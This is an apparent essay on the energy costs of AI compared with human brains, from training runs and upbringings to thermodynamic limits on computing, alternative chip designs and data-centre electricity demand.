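| One ancestor at a time for 300,000 years | 0.26 |
| Everyone who has ever lived | 2.6 million |
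| The nervous systems in our evolutionary history | 560 billion |
| Everything photosynthesis has captured in 600 million years | 500 trillion |
| Grok 4's final run, for comparison | 0.31 |

Estimates of the energy used by evolution can vary by a factor of 10¹⁵, so they are not much use in a comparison. A better reason to leave evolution out is that AI depends on it too. Language models learn from text that people wrote, on chips that people designed, so counting evolution would add the same amount to the human total and the model's total.

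Evolution also may not resemble training at all. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits, while the brain's synapses may store about 10¹⁵ bits. Genes therefore cannot specify the strength of each synapse, and a child has to learn most of these strengths, whereas fine-tuning starts with every weight already set. *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* treats the genome as more like the code of a learning program than like a trained network. On that view, evolution corresponds to the research that finds a good design, and childhood to the training run. But genes can also fix some behaviour, as when a foal walks within hours of birth, so both analogies are loose.

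### How much data learning takes

A person learns to talk, read and reason from far less text than a model does. Foxxe Labs estimates that a modern model trains on about 25 trillion words, 50,000 times the half a billion words a devoted reader reads in a lifetime.

Training Llama 3.1 took far more energy than a person's brain uses while learning language, mainly because the model needed about 100,000 times as many words. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, and its GPUs used about 7 joules per word. Someone who hears or reads 15,000 words a day takes in about 110 million words by the age of 20, and over those years the brain uses 115 joules per word, about 16 times as much as the model.

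Counting only words understates how much data a child learns from, because children also learn from sight, sound and touch. Rough estimates of what a person takes in over a lifetime range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ bits, while Llama 3.1's training tokens would fill about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ bits. But most of what the eyes deliver is repetitive, and people born blind learn to speak and reason well without it. Comparing by words is therefore probably more accurate than comparing by bits, though nobody knows how much of their experience children need to learn to think.

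Cotra's report offers another comparison, by number of operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. If Grok 4's GPUs worked at half their peak rate, its final run took about 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 440 times as many. The run used 59,000 times as much energy as the brain did in those 30 years, so it used about 130 times as much per operation. The factors of 440 and 130 are both uncertain, because the estimate of the brain's operations could be 100 times too high or too low.

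Cotra gave only 5% weight to the idea that about 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train a transformative AI. She also multiplied the brain's figure by about 1,000 to allow for the inefficiency of machines, partly because models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She argued that companies had long been able to afford such a training run and would have done it if it worked. *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* replies that companies cannot run a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, and that an algorithm like the brain's should need about as little data as the brain does.

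If such an algorithm existed and needed 10²⁴ operations, B200 GPUs running at their rated efficiency would use about 120 megawatt-hours, as much energy as raising seven children. In practice it might take several hundred megawatt-hours. So current hardware alone does not explain why a training run uses thousands of times as much energy as raising a child, and the rest of the gap comes from how today's networks learn. But the essay assumes for the sake of argument that the brain's learning algorithm is very different from theirs, and its author does not fully believe this.

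Cotra also cited the researcher Paul Christiano's comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The artificial version tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make and took 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. Grok 4's final training run, which used as much energy as 17,700 human upbringings, falls within the first range. Chatbots are an exception to the second, since they use less energy than a person for short answers.

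### Learning while acting

People keep learning while they work, and the brain's 20 watts supply the energy for both. Olin-Ammentorp lists kinds of human learning that take from seconds, for a short-term memory, to months, for a skill, and estimates the energy of each by multiplying its duration by the body's 100 watts. By that method, an eight-hour night's sleep, which helps to fix memories, takes 0.8 kilowatt-hours, and three months of practice take about 220. He concedes that this counts the whole body's energy for changes in only parts of the brain, and he considers it an advantage of brains that they mostly update the regions an experience involves.

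A language model can use new information while that information is in the conversation, but its weights stay fixed. For the model to retain the information, its developer has to train it further, usually on large amounts of data. Olin-Ammentorp notes that there is not yet an efficient way to choose which of a modern language model's weights to change. Frequently updating an AI to adapt it to each home or workshop it was in would therefore take a lot of energy.

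### Sharing one education among many users

A developer can copy a trained model's weights to thousands of servers using very little energy, whereas nobody can copy one person's education into another person's brain. Every newborn inherits the results of evolution through DNA, but each child still has to learn to read.

Suppose training a model took 310 gigawatt-hours, Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The table divides this energy among the model's users and shows how long each user's share could power a 100-watt human body. The last column assumes that research and development used ten times as much energy as the final run.

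| Users | Share of the final run | Body's time on that share | Body's time including research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 310 megawatt-hours | 354 years | 3,540 years |
| 17,700 | 17.5 megawatt-hours | 20 years | 200 years |
| 1 million | 310 kilowatt-hours | 129 days | 3.5 years |
| 1 billion | 310 watt-hours | 3 hours | 31 hours |

With 1,000 users, training the model takes far more energy per user than a person's learning does, but with a billion users it takes about as much per user as a person needs to live for a morning. The last row is realistic for the most popular chatbot, since Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026.

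Comparing the work done is stricter than counting users, because someone who asks a few questions a week does not get the work of a whole educated adult. By that measure, a model would break even when its copies had done as much work as 17,700 people do over their careers. But a person may work for 40 years, while developers often replace a model within a year or so. Spread over 40 years, the energy used in an upbringing is 0.44 megawatt-hours per working year. To match that, a model that lasted one year would have to do the work of about 700,000 full-time people, or seven million if the energy used for research is included.

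The number of answers that share a training run also determines whether training or answering uses more energy. Foxxe Labs calculates that training Llama 3.1 used as much energy as about 1.2 billion answers, assuming long reasoned answers at 18 watt-hours each. At 0.3 watt-hours, a typical figure for a short answer, training would equal 72 billion answers. Grok 4's final training run would equal the energy of about a trillion short answers, which a billion users would request in a year if each sent three prompts a day.

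## How far brains and chips are from the physical limits

Better hardware would reduce the energy used both to train a model and to answer questions with it. Physics limits how much better the hardware can get, but people who know the physics well have disagreed about whether brains use ten times or a million times the minimum energy, because they disagree about what counts as a limit.

### Counting bit erasures in a brain

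At body temperature the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. If a brain spent all of its 20 watts on erasing bits at that price, it could erase

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

bits a second. By Olin-Ammentorp's estimate, a brain performs 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, so its energy would pay for roughly 10 million to 100 million erasures per operation. A B200 chip uses enough energy on one 16-bit multiply-accumulate to pay for 300 million.

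Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits, and nobody knows how many bits a brain has to erase to do what it does. The large gap is therefore not necessarily waste, even though the numbers involved are only a few bits long. Carlsmith used the calculation only to set an upper bound. If the brain has to erase at least one bit for every floating point operation that a computer would need to match it, then 7 × 10²¹ operations a second would be enough, which is seven million times his central estimate.

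Erasing a bit also comes close to the limit only when it is done very slowly. Johnston (2012), in *Wiping data will cost you energy*, describes the first experiment to measure the heat from erasing a single bit. Physicists used a laser to trap a tiny bead in either of two neighbouring wells, which stood for 0 and 1, and tracked the bead as it moved between them. The heat came close to the limit only when each erasure took tens of seconds, far longer than the milliseconds available to a neuron.

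One ATP molecule supplies about 27 times the Landauer limit, so a cellular process that uses at least one molecule per step cannot get closer to the limit than that.

### The case that brains are near the limit

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that a brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy for a machine of its kind and size. His estimate covers reliable bits, wires and analogue arithmetic.

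A device that stores a bit needs an energy barrier between its two states, or random thermal motion will flip it. The chance that heat carries the device over a barrier of height E is roughly

e^(−E/kT).

If the energy barrier protecting a bit equals the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, it fails half the time, so the bit is useless. At room temperature this limit is about 0.018 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). A barrier of 0.1 eV fails about 2% of the time, and one of 1 eV fails about twice in 10¹⁷ attempts. Cannell therefore takes 1 eV, more than 50 times the limit, as the energy needed for a reliable bit.

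He then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which copies the bit from its neighbour and pays that price again. This gives the essay's figure of 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, or a tenth of that for a less reliable signal with error correction. Real chips fall in this range, at about 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Cannell's figures imply about a billion metres of wiring in a brain, carrying an average of 10 bits a second, which would need

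10 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt,

or 0.1 watts for the less reliable signal.

Finally, Cannell treats synapses as analogue multipliers. An analogue device represents a number by an amount of something, such as the number of ions that cross a membrane. If N ions cross on average, the number varies at random by about √N, so the device can distinguish about √N levels. Eight-bit precision means 256 levels, which takes about 256², or 65,000, ions. Cannell allows 100,000, which takes about 6,000 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules, for each multiplication. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, a brain would need 0.1 to 1 watt for them.

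The two estimates add up to between 0.2 and 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts that Cannell assumes for the brain. They are also close to Levy and Calvert's energy budget for the cortex, which is 3.5 watts for communication and 0.1 watts for computation. The analogue estimate depends heavily on precision. Each bit of precision removed cuts the number of ions by a factor of four, so a 5-bit synapse would need only about 1,000 ions. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the precise ones account for most of the total.

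### The case for a gap of about a million

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a very different estimate in a 2021 passage that Cannell (2023) quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He put the brain's computation at about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, reasoning that neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of membrane after a spike. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, which may be close to perfectly efficient and has been evolving for over 1.5 billion years.

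If Yudkowsky is right, 40 microwatts could in principle be enough for the computation a brain does on 20 watts. That much power would allow 20 to 200 bit erasures per synaptic operation, a reasonable allowance for combining two short numbers.

Cannell replied that Yudkowsky was comparing an analogue multiplication with the flip of a simple switch. He also argued that if brains used a million times the minimum energy physics allows, chips should overtake them easily, but manufacturers are running out of ways to shrink transistors while brains are still ahead. The state of chip making is evidence about what silicon can do, which may be far short of what physics allows.

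*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a post by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, disputes Cannell's estimate. It argues that a device needs a high energy barrier to hold a bit reliably, but can recover most of the barrier's energy instead of turning it into heat. According to the post, physics requires the device to release only kT ln 2 as heat, however reliable the bit is.

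On multiplication, the post points out that nothing forces a designer to use analogue arithmetic. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, and erasing them takes at least

16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV,

about 19,000 times less than Cannell's 6,000 eV. At the brain's rate of synaptic operations, that would require between 4 and 36 microwatts. The brain would then be 0.5 million to 6 million times above the limit, which roughly agrees with Yudkowsky. But the multiplier would have to work out the product without erasing any of its intermediate results, which ordinary digital circuits do constantly.

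The post argues that moving a bit along a wire is different from erasing it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Some superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance, already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat. He counts brains among these and thinks the alternatives may never be practical at room temperature. Another commenter objected that "near thermodynamic limits" then sounds much stronger than what he had shown. Cannell agreed and said he should have written "limits for conventional computation". His judgement about what engineers can build could turn out to be wrong, whereas thermodynamic laws will hold for any future machine.

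### The prize for checking the argument

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Cannell's essay but could not judge it himself, so he offered a prize for checking it. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Yudkowsky asked how a synapse could be near any limit when it releases about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter per spike and then has to pump them back. In Lennie's energy budget, the receiving cell uses about 140,000 ATP molecules for each packet of glutamate, an energy nearly four million times the Landauer limit, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's doubt.

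Cannell replied that a synapse, besides passing on a pulse, stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it as the brain learns. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do the same, at 1 eV each, or perhaps ten times that with wiring. The top of this range, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per synaptic operation, can't be the minimum for a brain, because 7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would then take 110 watts, over five times what a brain uses.

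In *Time and Energy Costs to Erase a Bit* (2023), DaemonicSigil concluded that about kT of energy is enough to erase a bit, even very reliably, by lowering the barrier between its two states and then raising the energy of the unwanted one. An objector replied that this calculation averages over many bits, and that erasing one particular bit at one particular time is harder. The objector added that the barrier must also come down reliably, and that whatever controls it holds another bit that the machine has to remember or erase. The two sides did not settle the disagreement.

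#### Why wires use so much energy

The physicist Steven Byrnes agrees in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that chip wires lose about as much energy as Cannell says, but he disputes that physics requires losses that large.

A transistor switches cleanly only if its voltage is well above the thermal voltage kT/q, where q is the charge of an electron. That is 0.026 volts at room temperature, and Byrnes allows a factor of 20, which gives about 0.5 volts. The electrical noise on a wire is far smaller, about 0.035 millivolts at a chip's usual speed. With the same safety factor, a wire could carry a signal at 0.7 millivolts. Chips run wires and transistors at the same voltage because it is simpler. Since the energy lost depends on the square of the voltage, the wires use

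(500 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 500,000

times more energy than they need.

Byrnes describes several possible remedies, including tiny converters that raise the voltage just before each transistor, and mechanical switches that carry the charge of many electrons and so respond to a lower voltage. A group at IBM worked on one kind of converter and seems to have given up. Byrnes thinks some of these ideas are sound in principle but doesn't expect manufacturers to adopt them soon.

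He also rejects the picture of a wire as a row of tiles. On a short wire, the voltage rises everywhere at almost the same time, so neighbouring tiles never hold different values and there is nothing to erase. As a counterexample, the commenter spxtr, who works on nanoelectronics, calculated that a signal in a thick coaxial cable loses 0.05 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than the lower of Cannell's figures. Cannell replied that his figure was for thin wires packed as densely as possible, and that a cable saves energy by taking up more space.

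#### Heat and the meaning of an operation

*Brain Efficiency* also argues that heat stops brains from being much smaller. It calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, with the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. John Wentworth objected that the formula is for an object that loses heat only by radiation, whereas blood cools a brain and a heat sink cools a chip. Cannell replied that he meant the temperature without any such cooling. The essay's claim that a brain running at a billion steps a second would be hotter than the sun's surface also leaves out this cooling. It doesn't predict the brain's actual temperature, though such a brain would need extraordinary cooling.

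Another commenter questioned whether synaptic operations measure useful work. Simulating the particles in a box of gas might take 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but the gas isn't calculating anything. Similarly, a brain could use close to the minimum energy needed for everything its synapses do, even if thinking requires far less. Cannell regards this as a question about the brain's software rather than its hardware.

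Gietelink Oldenziel announced four winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), among them Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and spxtr. He judged the entries by how much they added to the debate, not by who was right. He had initially been sympathetic to Cannell but now thought the model of wires as tiles was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

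After these objections, there is little support for the claim that a brain is near a thermodynamic limit. Yudkowsky's figure is the more plausible estimate of the gap between a brain and the best machine that physics permits, although nobody knows how to build that machine. The limit for conventional chips is a better test for machines that people know how to build.

### The floor for conventional chips

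The fourth prizewinner, Ege Erdil, estimated this limit with Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They considered operations on 4-bit numbers and added up the energy needed to switch transistors and charge wires.

A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time. An operation therefore takes at least 30 switches, and up to 3,000 with control circuits and other overhead. Because the result has to be reliable, each switch releases between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. Each switch also charges a wire 12.5 to 190 nanometres long. The wires' capacitance per millimetre has barely changed since 2007, so the estimate assumes it can fall at most tenfold. It also assumes the voltage can fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. At the middle of each range, the transistors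 and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu then drew many random combinations of values from these ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation, uncertain by about a factor of five either way.

The room this leaves for improvement depends on how many bits the numbers have. The estimate assumes that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which puts the limit at 207 times the efficiency of an H100 and about 130 times that of a B200. But real chips gain less from shorter numbers. At the same power, a B200 performs only four times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so the limit for 4-bit operations is about 500 times its efficiency. If efficiency continues to double every two and a half years, chips would close a 130-fold gap in about 18 years and a 500-fold gap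 in about 22.

Cannell put the gap for 2021 GPUs at 10 to 100 times. His energy figure for a synapse is closer to the paper's. Quadrupling the paper's energy for a 4-bit operation gives about 5,300 eV for an 8-bit one, close to his 6,000 eV for an analogue multiplication. He and the paper used different methods, which is some reason to trust these numbers as estimates for conventional hardware.

However, they do not put the brain within a factor of ten of the floor. A brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. If each counts as one 4-bit operation, the brain uses 130 to 1,300 times as much energy as the floor, and if each counts as one 8-bit operation, 34 to 340 times as much. The comparison is unfair to the brain, because its 20 watts also power memory, long-distance signals and upkeep, while the floor covers little more than arithmetic and the short wires around it.

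Memory makes the floor hard to reach, because reading a 4-bit weight from main memory takes about 20 picojoules today. A chip whose arithmetic ran at the floor would have to use each weight nearly 100,000 times per read before the arithmetic used as much energy as the reading.

The energy floor applies only to chips that work digitally, keep memory separate from arithmetic, and turn the energy of every switch into heat. Researchers are trying to remove each of these conditions.

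### Putting memory and computation together

Some chips store their weights beside the circuits that use them, as synapses do. IBM's NorthPole chip has no conventional main memory and spreads 224 megabytes among its processing cores. In 2024 IBM reported that 16 NorthPole cards, drawing 672 watts, ran a language model with 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens a second, with each user waiting less than a millisecond per token. IBM claimed about 73 times as many tokens per joule as the GPU with the shortest delay, which was using small, inefficient batches to keep the delay short.

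NorthPole loses its energy advantage when the GPU it is compared with runs a full batch. NorthPole used about 0.024 joules per token, or 7.9 picojoules for each use of a weight. A B200 running Qwen 3 32B for 512 users needs only 4.7 picojoules per use, though each user waits at least 77 milliseconds per token. NorthPole is made with an older manufacturing process, so a version made with a newer one would use less energy.

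A larger system that IBM described in 2025 needs 288 cards and 30 kilowatts to run three copies of a model with 8 billion weights, because each card has little memory. With 28 users per copy and 2.8 milliseconds between tokens, it produces about 30,000 tokens a second, or one token per joule. The B200 gets more than six tokens per joule from a model four times the size.

Taalas, a Canadian startup, has gone further and builds the weights of one particular model into the chip's wiring. In February 2026 it said that its first chip could run Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, and that a server with ten of these cards draws 2.5 kilowatts. If so, each use of a weight takes about 1.8 picojoules. The company had to shorten many of the weights to 3 bits, which made the answers somewhat worse. Each new model also requires a new chip.

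| System | Model | Picojoules per use of a weight |
|---|---|---|
| B200, one user (extrapolated) | Qwen 3 32B | 310 |
| B200, 512 users | Qwen 3 32B | 4.7 |
| 16 NorthPole cards | 3 billion weights | 7.9 |
| Taalas chip (company's figures) | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 |
| Human brain, per synaptic operation | | 0.03–0.29 |

The figures for the B200 and NorthPole exclude the rest of the server, and the systems use numbers of different bit lengths. Still, combining memory with computation gives the largest gain when a system serves a single user.

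### Analogue chips

An analogue chip can multiply using the electrical properties of its components. It stores each weight as the conductance of a component, a measure of how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage V to a conductance G produces a current GV, and the currents from components that share a wire add up. One row of components therefore performs many multiply-accumulates at once without moving any weights.

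High precision is difficult for analog chips. By the rule that Cannell uses for synapses, going from 4 to 8 bits takes 256 times as many charges. The chip also has to convert its currents back into digital numbers, which can take more energy than the multiplication, and its conductances drift over time.

In 2023 an IBM team ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five analogue chips, and the network was nearly as accurate as it was in ordinary software. The chips performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, which is within the brain's range of 3.5 to 35 trillion. However, the network was about 700 times smaller than Qwen 3 32B.

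In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described a processor that multiplies with light. It ran standard networks for recognising images and processing text, with accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. Nvidia's B200 is rated at 1.1 trillion multiply-accumulates per joule, so the light-based processor does not yet save energy.

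Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that an optical computer could classify simple images using a few thousand weights. They estimated that a larger version, which has not been built, could perform 500 trillion operations per joule, more than 100 times as many as a leading GPU. Even that would be less than half the physical limit for digital chips at the same 8-bit precision, which is about 1,200 trillion operations per joule.

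### Spiking chips

Intel's Loihi 2, a chip designed for spiking networks, keeps memory and computation together and updates a unit only when its inputs change. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model with 370 million weights to the chip, replacing its matrix multiplications with simpler steps. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as an ordinary language model on a small GPU and used half the energy.

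That saving is much smaller than the 13-fold one that Delimpasis and colleagues estimated for a speech-recognition network by counting operations. The difference may come partly from the network and partly from the energy for moving data, which such counts leave out. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced much larger spiking language models in 2025, with up to 76 billion weights, but ran them on ordinary GPUs, so their claims about energy are also estimates.

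### Reversible logic

Conventional chips lose energy because they connect each wire abruptly to the power supply. A circuit can lose much less if it raises the voltage gradually. For a wire with capacitance C and resistance R, charged over a time t much longer than RC, the energy lost is about

(RC ÷ t) × CV².

If a circuit charges a capacitance C to a voltage V through a resistance R at constant current, and takes ten times RC to do it, it dissipates 0.1 CV², a fifth of the usual ½CV². If it takes a hundred times RC, it dissipates a fiftieth of the usual amount. The circuit can then recover most of the stored energy and reuse it.

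To go below the Landauer limit, a computer must also avoid erasing bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that it can do this by keeping every intermediate result, copying the answer and then running the calculation backwards to return the rest of the memory to its starting state. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* describes decades of later work on reducing the extra time and memory that such methods need. Cannell doubts that they will ever be practical, because small errors build up in a reversible circuit, while a conventional one removes noise each time it erases a bit.

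Many slow reversible circuits working side by side would come close to the ideal parallel computers that Konopik and colleagues modelled, but leakage would still limit the energy saved.

Vaire Computing, a British startup, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy in simple circuits. It has not shown a chip that runs a neural network.

### Superconducting logic

Superconducting chips replace transistors with Josephson junctions, pairs of superconductors separated by a very thin barrier, and their wires lose almost no energy. Niobium, the usual material, must be cooled to about 4 kelvin. The Landauer limit is about 70 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature, but an ideal refrigerator uses about 70 joules of work to remove each joule of heat. The two effects cancel, so cooling a computer does not get around the limit.

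Cooling could still help a machine far above the limit. In 2020 researchers at Yokohama National University built a simple 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 junctions, each of which used about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation. Refrigerators need up to 1,000 joules of electricity to remove one joule of heat at the processor's operating temperature, which raises the figure to as much as 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Switching the most efficient transistor gates takes about 70 times as much energy.

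The processor could do arithmetic and move numbers between registers, but it did not run a neural network. A language model would need billions of weights close to the junctions, and superconducting memories are still far less dense than ordinary ones. If the weights stayed in ordinary memory outside the refrigerator, fetching them would take as much energy as before.

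## Whether electricity limits the development of AI

Conventional chips may one day use a hundredth of the energy they use now, but developers have to train and run their models on the chips they can buy today. The electricity for those chips could hold AI back by costing too much or by becoming available too late.

### What a human-level agent's electricity would cost

Jacob Cannell estimates in *Brain Efficiency* that a human-level AI might draw about a kilowatt on 2021 hardware. In the discussion under the essay, he estimated that the power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that this cost is negligible for a machine that could do a person's job. He concluded that energy is not a "taut" constraint, meaning one that limits how much anyone can build.

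Cannell agreed that the cost of energy would probably not hold back the first human-level systems. But he argued that energy limits how far chips can improve, and that the world generates too little power to run AI with much more computing capacity than all human brains combined. He also expected electricity to become a larger part of the cost over time, because chips would improve more slowly and owners would keep them longer.

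His $2,000 is on the high side, since it implies a price of 23 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's model of data-centre costs uses an average American industrial price of 8.34 cents and adds 14% to the computers' power for cooling and power conversion, which would bring the bill to about $830 a year. Hardware costs much more. Cannell's estimates of the rent for one agent's share of the GPUs, including power, ran from $5,000 a year at the cheapest market prices to $20,000 for data-centre models, so $830 of electricity would make up between 4% and 17% of the rent.

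Steven Byrnes made a similar argument in the discussion of the prize for checking Cannell's essay, but assumed a much less efficient machine. A computer that drew 1,000 times as much power as a brain, or 20 kilowatts, would use $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while his local minimum wage was $14.25. A machine could therefore draw about 7,000 times a brain's power before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. Cannell similarly thought that an AI could not compete with people if it were 10,000 times less energy efficient.

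Nobody has built the machines in these examples, but the agents that people already use are cheap to power. Zeke Hausfather's coding agents used about 3 kilowatt-hours a day by his estimate, and that electricity would cost 25 cents.

### Electricity's share of the cost of computing

Epoch AI's model describes a typical data centre that a large American technology company owns and runs, with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. It costs $8.5 billion a year, counting the price of the hardware and buildings spread over their working lives and the return that investors expect. The model assumes that the computers draw 71% of their rated power on average, so the electricity bill is

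1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

a year. That is 7% of the total, which supports Kokotajlo's guess that energy made up less than a tenth of the cost of computing.

The model also gives a way to test Cannell's prediction that electricity's share will grow as owners keep their chips for longer.

| Working life of the computers | Total cost per year | Electricity's share |
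|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13 billion | 4.5% |
| Epoch's main case | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| 7 years | $7 billion | 8.4% |

Cannell is right about the direction, but going from three years to seven still leaves electricity below a tenth of the cost. Its price would have to rise more than 13-fold, to about $1.12 per kilowatt-hour, before electricity cost as much as everything else combined. Much cheaper chips would also raise electricity's share.

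The electricity bill excludes the equipment that delivers the power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports the broker Bernstein's estimates that generators and turbines make up about 6% of the cost of building a data centre, transformers 5% and backup power supplies 4%. Bernstein's figures imply a total of around $30 billion per gigawatt, so this equipment costs roughly $4.5 billion. Epoch counts about 13% of a building's cost toward each year's costs, and at that rate the equipment adds nearly $600 million a year, as much as the electricity. With the equipment included, energy's share of the cost is closer to 14%. This estimate is rough because it combines two models with different assumptions, but energy would still be a small part of the total.

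This gives owners a reason to pay a high price for power that comes quickly. A finished gigawatt data centre standing idle for lack of electricity would still cost its owner about $660 million a month. Paying three times the normal price for electricity for a year would add $1.2 billion, less than the cost of two months' delay. Ostrovsky argues more generally that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power.

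### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up from 270 in 2020, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. Demand grew by 17% in 2025, which implies about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. The Energy Institute, an industry body, gives a much higher figure of 788 terawatt-hours for 2025, but this includes cryptocurrency mining.

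The IEA's total for data centres is about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Our World in Data puts the share in the United States at 5%, with probably about 2% for data centres that focus on AI. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* attributes its higher figure to the IEA. The 5% figure fits the other numbers better, because 7% of America's roughly 4,200 terawatt-hours would be nearly 300, or about 60% of the world's data-centre use, and the IEA put the American share at 45% in 2024.

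For AI alone, Epoch AI counted the chips that the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, then multiplied the number of each by its rated power and by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling, which gave about 30 gigawatts. If all that equipment drew 71% of its maximum, it would use 187 terawatt-hours a year, a little under 40% of the IEA's figure for all data centres. That is close to the American split of 2% out of 5%. The 187 terawatt-hours is probably more than AI used in 2025, because many of the chips were new and some were not yet running.

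Data centres used to take on new work without using much more electricity, because companies were moving their computing from inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centres. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that most of the savings from this move are over, and that AI companies build efficient facilities from the start, so nearly all the growth in computing now adds to electricity demand. Chips and software are still getting more efficient, but according to Ostrovsky, larger models and more customers have outweighed those savings.

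In 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, slightly more than Japan's total consumption. Reaching that level requires growth of about 14% a year from 2025, less than the 17% growth in 2025 itself. In the United States, data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates, according to TrendForce, that this share could reach 11.8% in 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%.

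Ostrovsky extrapolates steeper growth. If recent trends continue, American AI data centres alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry drew in 2025. If the data centres ran at 71% of their 100 gigawatts, they would use about 620 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 14% of the country's electricity.

Even this assumes that growth slows. Ostrovsky reports that AI's power needs have roughly doubled every year. At that rate, 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would become 960 by the end of 2030, about a quarter of the average electrical power the world uses now. No utility is planning for anything like that, so the annual doubling will have to end within a few years, whatever the cause.

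### Getting power to one place

Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity, but they cluster in a few regions, so a small number of grids have to serve most of the demand. Individual sites have also grown very fast. In mid-2024 xAI began operating Colossus 1, a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, after 122 days of work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since then. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that rate, the largest site would approach a gigawatt by the autumn of 2026. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt doubled about every 23 months. Meta expects to open the first phase of a data centre with 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as Seattle uses at its peak, by early 2028.

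A utility cannot connect a customer of that size with its existing equipment. A data centre takes only a year or two to build, but the utility may need new power lines, which the IEA said in 2025 take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. The agency also found that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and that about a fifth of planned data-centre projects could face delays as a result. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025.

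Many owners have therefore built their own power plants beside their data centres, usually with gas turbines. xAI needed them to get its Memphis data centre running as quickly as it did. But companies often have to wait for large turbines too, since only three manufacturers make most of the world's supply, and one of them, GE Vernova, had sold its production through 2028 by late 2025. Smaller turbines and engines are easier to get but usually burn more fuel for each unit of electricity.

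On-site plants also cause local problems. xAI's turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) cites a survey in which three-quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities, and reports that activists had organised more than 130 protests.

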